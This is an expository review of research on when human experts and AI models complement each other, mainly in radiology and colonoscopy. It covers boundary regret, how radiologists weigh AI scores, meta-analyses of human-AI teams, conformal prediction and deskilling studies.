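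Calling the images indistinguishable also overstates what the networks had missed, because the researchers grouped the images by the networks' yes-or-no answers rather than their scores. A network may have scored one patient 0.55 and another 0.99 while giving both the same answer, and those scores might have contained some of the information the radiologists added. The correct answers also came from other radiologists, so the three radiologists may partly have been predicting their colleagues' habits rather than the state of the lung.

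### Extra facts or a better reading

Residual information can come from two sources. The expert may have contextual information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, or she may read the same image better than the model does. Both may be present at once, and Alur and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish between them.

The difference affects how the model can be improved. If the expert knows that a patient takes blood thinners, further training on the same inputs will not supply that fact, so someone has to record it. If she responds to a texture in the image that the model has not learned to use, she has a tacit skill that the model might learn with more training, perhaps on her verdicts.

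If the inputs are identical, the swap test can rule out the possibility that the expert read them better than the model, because they contain no differences to notice. It can't do this when the inputs are only similar. The X-ray study ruled out contextual information by showing the radiologists only the image, so whatever they added must have come from reading it differently from those eight networks. The networks date from 2021 or earlier, and a newer one might already detect what the radiologists added.

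What counts as context also depends on how engineers describe a case to the model. In another of Alur and colleagues' examples, people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The model received 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But people's guesses still carried information about the outcome within every group of photographs that decision trees of limited size could not tell apart. People were therefore using information missing from the 33 facts. That information was presumably visible in the photograph, so a network that received the whole picture might have found it.

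Contextual information can also be tacit. An emergency doctor may sense that a patient looks ill without being able to say why, and the nine items in the bleeding score do not record that impression. If the model were given a video of the patient, it would have the missing information, and the remaining problem would be interpreting it.

Hospitals could separately measure what radiologists learn from images and what they learn from patients' histories. Radiologists would first judge the images alone and later judge them again with the histories. Any information the first judgements add to the model's predictions would come from reading the images, and any further information in the second would come from the histories. If engineers then trained a better model and repeated the first round, they would learn how much of the radiologists' skill at reading images the model had acquired.

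### When information changes no decision

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the emergency-room data and sorted patients into seven groups that small decision trees could not divide further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But using those decisions to predict outcomes for 724 new patients reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

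They also considered rules that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. One rule left only one group to the doctor and handled the other 86% of patients automatically. It admitted 54% of the patients who could have gone home, while doctors admitted 77%. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who needed hospital care, below the doctors' 99.7% and the guidelines' minimum of 99%. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a patient who needs care, and no measure of information can determine that.

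Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a general objection. (This is a different Shah.) They argue that tests for residual information measure the wrong thing, because information is worth something to a clinic only if it changes what the clinic does. They propose measuring *boundary regret* instead:

1. Start with the model's probability for a case and choose the action with the highest expected reward.
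2. Update the probability with the expert's judgement.
3. Using the updated probability, subtract the expected reward of the original action from that of the best action. The difference is the boundary regret.

The gain from listening to the expert is zero whenever the original action is still the best one. Averaged over everything she might say, this gain equals the value of consulting her, because her possible judgements, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the model's original probability. A clinic that ignored her would therefore do as well on average as before, and its whole gain from listening comes from the cases in which it changes its action.

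With equal rewards, the clinic in the 200-scan example earns 1 for treating a patient with the disease, 1 for leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 for a mistake. Treating is then better than not treating if the probability of disease is above 0.5. For these scans the probability is exactly 0.5, so the two actions are tied, and if the clinic treats everyone it earns 0.5 per patient. If the expert says "positive", the probability rises to 0.7 and treating is still best. If she says "negative", it falls to 0.3. Treating would then earn 0.3 and not treating 0.7, so the boundary regret is 0.4. She says "negative" half of the time, so consulting her is worth 0.2 per patient.

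Now suppose the treatment is dangerous, so sparing a healthy patient is worth 5 while treating a sick one is still worth 1. The clinic should then treat only if the probability of illness is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The expert can move the probability to 0.7 or 0.3, but both are below the threshold, so consulting her is worth nothing. Consulting her is also worth nothing if the rewards are reversed, because the threshold is then 1/6 and the clinic should treat everyone. In all three situations, her judgement reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

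The objection also applies to the swap test. Each of the 42 harmful swaps would have sent home a patient who needed care and admitted one who did not, so the doctors' choices were better than the reverse, no matter how much worse one kind of error is than the other. But if missing a serious bleed is bad enough, admitting both patients would have been better still, and the doctors' extra information would not have mattered.

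Still, information that doesn't change a decision on its own may change it when combined with other information. Suppose a second expert is as good as the first and their errors are unrelated. If both say "positive", the probability rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, which is just above the threshold of 5/6. Consulting both experts is worth 0.02 per patient, even though consulting either alone is worth nothing. A clinic that tested each expert separately and dropped both would lose this gain. A new option, such as a harmless further test, could also make an expert's information useful. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume a fixed set of actions and rewards.

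### Three thresholds for the same X-rays

Shah and colleagues tested their argument on 500 chest X-rays from the same competition. They combined a network with each of five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. They took the majority verdict of the other four radiologists as the right answer. Adding a reader's verdict improved the predictions, lowering the log-loss (the −ln *p* error used in training) by 0.387 on average, which corresponds to assigning about one and a half times as much probability to the right answer.

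They then calculated boundary regret for three sets of rewards and simulated a hospital whose radiologists could review only 10% of cases. The hospital could choose the cases with the highest expected boundary regret, those closest to the treatment threshold, or those for which it expected the radiologist to add the most information.

| Threshold for treating | Pairs with any boundary regret, of 25 | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret | Reward gained per 100 cases, choosing by boundary regret | Choosing by closeness to the threshold | Choosing by information |
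|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 11.2% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 1/6 | 25 | 28.3% | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| 5/6 | 7 | 97.4% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

"Strongest disagreements" are the tenth of cases in which the radiologist differed most from the network. At a threshold of 5/6, nearly all of them would have left the decision unchanged. With equal rewards, the more the radiologist improved the prediction in a case, the more boundary regret the case tended to have, with an average correlation of 0.48. At 5/6, the correlation was −0.11 in the seven pairs for which the researchers could calculate it.

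Choosing cases by information did worse than choosing them by boundary regret at every threshold, which supports the objection. But reviewing the cases closest to the threshold gave most of the same advantage without any estimate of what the radiologist knew. Boundary regret did clearly better than this only with equal rewards.

The network was also weak. With equal rewards, even reviews of randomly chosen cases improved about four decisions in ten, so the network alone must have been wrong at least that often. Some of the improvement may not have come from the radiologists. The formula that added their verdicts could also correct scores that were systematically too high or too low, whereas the researchers' adjustment of the network's own scores could only stretch or shrink them around 0.5. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had refitted the network's scores in the same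 way without the verdicts.

Experts may matter less when the model is better. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with highly accurate networks that classify small everyday photographs. Even when a person disagreed strongly with the network, the boundary regret was zero about 95% of the time.

The choice of rewards matters more than the choice between similar methods. When the researchers ranked the chest X-rays once with equal rewards and once with a fivefold reward for treating a sick patient, the top 20% of the two lists shared no cases. A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can determine where it needs its radiologists.

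### What each side adds to the other

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, whose work the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026, had already put a value on information through its effect on rewards. Let *R* be the highest average reward that an ideal decision-maker could earn from a given set of information. The value that an expert adds to a model is then

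*R*(model and expert) − *R*(model)

and the value that the model adds to the expert is *R*(model and expert) − *R*(expert). To estimate these, researchers train one predictor on the first judgement alone and another on both, choose the best action from each prediction, and compare the rewards. Because a predictor can also take text or images as input, the method doesn't need matched cases or yes-or-no verdicts.

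In their chest X-ray example, Guo and colleagues used blood tests for signs of heart trouble as the right answer, which avoids judging radiologists by the opinions of other radiologists. They compared five networks with the radiologists' written reports. Combining the reports with any of the networks gave more information than either source alone. The design does not show whether the radiologists' extra information came from reading the images better or from knowing more about the patients, since a report may mention why a doctor ordered the X-ray.

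The reward in this example was 1 minus the squared error of a predicted probability. The "action" is then the probability itself, so any change in belief changes the action and has some value. For the 200 scans, consulting the expert would be worth 0.04, exactly the fall in squared error from Alur and colleagues' theorem, so the two approaches do not conflict. Guo and colleagues' formula would also give 0.2 with equal rewards and zero at a threshold of 5/6. Their result shows that radiologists and networks can improve each other's predictions, but a hospital would have to use its own rewards to find out whether this should change any patient's treatment.

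All these values assume that someone makes the best possible use of the information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may misinterpret an AI's output or give it too much or too little weight. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they asked 421 people to estimate house prices with help from one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from the participants, so by one measure it could have added more than twice as much as the other. But it reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. In a separate task, detecting faked videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, but the judgements of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

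## What happens when experts see a model's predictions

In most clinics that use AI, the radiologist sees the program's score, weighs it against her own impression and decides, rather than combining the two judgements with a formula. Any information she has that the score doesn't reflect will help the patient only if she also gives the score the right weight.

### No gain from a more accurate program

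Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine their own judgement with a model's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and used chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologist gave the probability that the patient had it and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

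The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with an AI program's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The program, CheXpert, had been trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and did not use clinical histories. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Most of them saw each patient only once, but 68 judged the same patients with and without the predictions.

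Five experienced chest specialists supplied the right answers, and a condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. By this standard, the program had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the right answer by 4%.

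When the radiologists could see the program's predictions, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to them, so they had not ignored the program. They became more accurate when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. These two effects cancelled out. The predictions also made radiologists more accurate if they would otherwise have been unsure, and less accurate if they would otherwise have been confident that the patient was healthy. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

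Some of the improvement from seeing the histories may mean only that the radiologists came to share the expectations of the five specialists, who had read the same histories. CheXpert dates from 2019, but its age cannot explain why radiologists failed to benefit from a program that was more accurate than most of them.

### Two errors in weighing a score

The radiologists' mistakes are easier to see in odds than in probabilities. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, because four such patients have the condition for every one who does not. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with the condition than among those without it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's opinion after she has seen the score as

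log(odds after) = *b* · log(likelihood ratio of the score) + *d* · log(odds before)

Someone who weighed everything correctly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and would use the likelihood ratio that the score has for a person who has already examined the X-ray. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, using the radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the predictions. The radiologists gave the score much less weight than their own opinion, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people update their beliefs, also found that people give AI advice too little weight.

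The radiologists also wrongly treated the score as independent of what they had seen themselves. The equation fitted their answers best when it used the likelihood ratio the score would have for someone who had not looked at the X-ray.

Suppose half of the patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. The program then puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%, which is also 4 to 1. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies 4 by 4 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the program based its prediction on the same shadow, she has counted one piece of evidence twice, and the odds are still 4 to 1.

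With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, her odds would be 4^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 4.9 to 1. The two errors nearly cancel out here, because she underweights a score that should have had no weight. If the program's score had reflected independent evidence that she had missed, 16 to 1 would have been right and she would have been much too cautious.

Treating the score as independent can also push her in the wrong direction. Suppose that only one patient in ten has the condition. She has seen a clear shadow and thinks the probability is 80%, while the program reports 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so it looks like evidence *for* the condition and makes her more confident. But a program that gives only 30% to an image with such a clear shadow has probably detected signs that the condition is absent, so she should become less confident. Treating the score as independent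 reversed its meaning in this way in 22.5% of the assessments that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, and in those cases the predictions made radiologists less accurate. Underweighting the predictions could not have reduced accuracy by itself, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves.

The radiologist can avoid double counting only if she knows how much of the score comes from evidence she has already used. She can often work this out for facts she can state. If the history mentions a persistent cough and the program never received the history, its score cannot include the cough. A visual impression is much harder to check. If she cannot say whether the edge or the texture of a shadow bothered her, and the score comes without an explanation, she cannot compare her cues with the program's. A heat map would not solve this, because it shows which areas of the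 image the program responded to but not which features of those areas mattered.

Past cases can show how much her evidence overlaps with the program's, even if nobody can name the cues they share. Suppose a hospital's records show that when she and the program both say 80%, 80% of the patients turn out to have pneumonia. Then the program's agreement adds nothing to her estimate, and a formula fitted to those records would take this into account.

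Engineers could also reduce the overlap by changing the program. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate program may help people more if it uses information they do not already have. By that reasoning, a program trained on laboratory results would be more useful to some radiologists than one that reads X-rays more accurately.

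### Deciding and creating

The same is true outside radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

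People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But complementarity requires them to beat whichever was better alone, and on average they did worse than that:

| Experiments | *g*, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
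| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, as it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people doing creative tasks can leave the routine parts to the AI and supply the ideas themselves. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

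One set of experiments used the same procedure for several tasks. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

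It is also hard for an expert to improve on a more accurate program because the program is more often right when they disagree. Suppose a program is right on 90 of 100 cases, a radiologist is right on 80, and both are right on 74. They disagree on 22 cases, of which the program has 16 right and she has six. If she keeps her own answer in half of each group, she corrects three of the program's errors but introduces eight new ones, leaving 85 cases right. To beat the program, she has to correct more errors than she introduces, even though the program is right in nearly three quarters of their disagreements.

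*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives conditions of this kind and applies them to seven clinical case studies. It describes a "dominance trap", in which people correct a program less often because it has a strong advantage over them, and so stop correcting it even in cases they could have got right. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations, information and decisions who took part in the Wharton discussion with Moehring, adds that as programs improve, it will cost employers more to motivate careful checking, because each check is less likely to find an error.

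The experiments in the meta-analysis are old by AI standards, but doctors have had similar difficulties with a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

### Explanations and wrong advice

People sometimes give advice too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested BI-RADS ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,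 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the program's predictions too little weight, so the form of the advice may matter. A radiologist can easily adopt a finished rating on her own scale, but she has to combine a probability with her own estimate. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, which suggests that people are not especially gullible about machines.

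Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations, which should help people recognise wrong advice, had no significant effect on combined performance. A 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues suggests why. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can be persuasive even when the answer it supports is wrong.

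People may need to see how often the persuasive arguments turn out to be wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had received outcome feedback. Only ten papers included any conditions with feedback. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

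When participants had explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This is a correlation across studies, none of which randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time.

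The idea is still plausible. If an explanation highlights a pen mark and the mole turns out to be harmless, the doctor learns something about when to distrust the program. With only the explanation, she can judge only whether it seems plausible, and with only the outcome, she doesn't learn what to look out for next time. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback helped people learn to weigh cues, but learning when a program fails may be easier if the explanation shows the relevant cue. In a clinic, though, the doctor may learn the outcome late or never.

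### Keeping the two judgements apart

If experts combine a score with their own judgement badly, a hospital can arrange the work so that they do not have to.

To combine the judgements statistically, the radiologist records her probability before seeing the program's score, and a formula fitted to past cases combines the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, with radiologists who had read the patients' histories, the combination would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone, and would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' judgements could therefore improve on the program's predictions when combined by formula, even though seeing those predictions had not improved the radiologists' own judgement. Berger and colleagues say that gains from combining separate judgements statistically are well documented.

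This method suits tacit knowledge, because the radiologist only has to give a number, and the formula weights it based on past cases. But she has to read every case, and the hospital needs enough cases with known answers to fit the formula. She may also change what she reports once she knows about the formula. For example, if she expects it to give her unease little weight, she might report 95% when she believes 70%, and the weights fitted to her earlier answers would no longer be right. Agarwal and colleagues left such strategic responses to future research.

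Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to work out whether the program or a radiologist should decide each case, given only the program's score. The answer depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For shadows in the lung, the program should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the predictions. At the point with the fewest costly errors, this arrangement would produce better decisions than radiologists reading every case alone and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs.

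These figures come from a calculation, not from a hospital that worked this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average *g* was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, tested a partial version of this. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the radiologists could also see the program's results. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55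 per 1,000, against 1.76).

MASAI is much stronger evidence of benefit to patients than a laboratory experiment, and it shows that seeing a program's results need not make radiologists worse. It does not establish complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the program alone. A radiologist also looked at every image. If low-scoring images went to the program alone, no radiologist would be there to notice a suspicious patch. Van Winkel and colleagues found 15 cancers with scores below 10%, each of which at least one radiologist had considered suspicious. Under that rule, detecting them would have depended on the program.

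**Narrowing the options.** The program can also rule out some answers and leave the choice among the rest to the expert. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, explain a common way of doing this, called conformal prediction:

1. Engineers take past cases with known answers, say 99 of them, and record the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each.
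2. They choose the cut-off that 90 of those 99 probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For a new case, the program offers every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If new cases resemble the old ones, the right answer will be on the list at least 90% of the time.
4. The expert has to choose from the list.

If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.50, fluid 0.35, collapse 0.10 and cancer 0.05, the list contains only pneumonia and fluid, and the radiologist must choose between them. She does not have to decide how far to trust the model, because that was settled when the list was made.

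Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a similar method with 1,600 people playing a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, players chose a burning square to put out. An AI scored the squares, and players could choose only from those with scores close enough to the best one. A setting controlled how close the scores had to be, from 0, which left almost no choice, to 1, which allowed every option. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the AI alone.

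That is a case of complementarity in the situation where Vaccaro and colleagues usually found losses, though the margin over the AI is small and the players were not experts. Narrowing the options also helps less when there are only two possible answers. A list with one answer leaves the decision to the program and a list with both leaves it to the radiologist, so the method becomes another way of assigning each case to one or the other. With more answers, the list may omit the right one. In the example above, if the list omitted cancer, a radiologist who suspected it for reasons she could not name would be unable to choose it.

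### Skill without the program

All these arrangements assume that the expert's own judgement stays as good as it was, but regular use of a program may make doctors worse when it is off. Experience also does not necessarily lead doctors to use a program in the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists diagnosing blood clots in the lung with AI differed widely in how often they disagreed with the program, even after five years.

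In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such an effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen. The program was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after.

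The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the program was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The program may not have caused the fall. Every clinic introduced it at about the same time, so there were no doctors without AI for comparison. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three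 months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI. Earlier trials suggested that AI should raise the rate by about eight points. Here it was slightly lower than before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. This is another reason for caution, because something other than lost skill may have reduced detection both with and without AI. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests instead that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

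A later trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
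|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so a large lasting loss is unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate one.

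The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the program's mark may search less thoroughly but still know what an adenoma looks like, and may go back to searching properly once the program is gone.

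A Japanese study also provides evidence against a general decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

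The doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had all learned to find growths before they used the program. The less experienced Norwegians found more growths with its help, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained when they worked without it. The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, still worked faster when their assistant broke down. They had read whole sentences that they could remember and reuse. The colonoscopy program marked a spot, and the doctors had to work out for themselves how it differed from the tissue around it.
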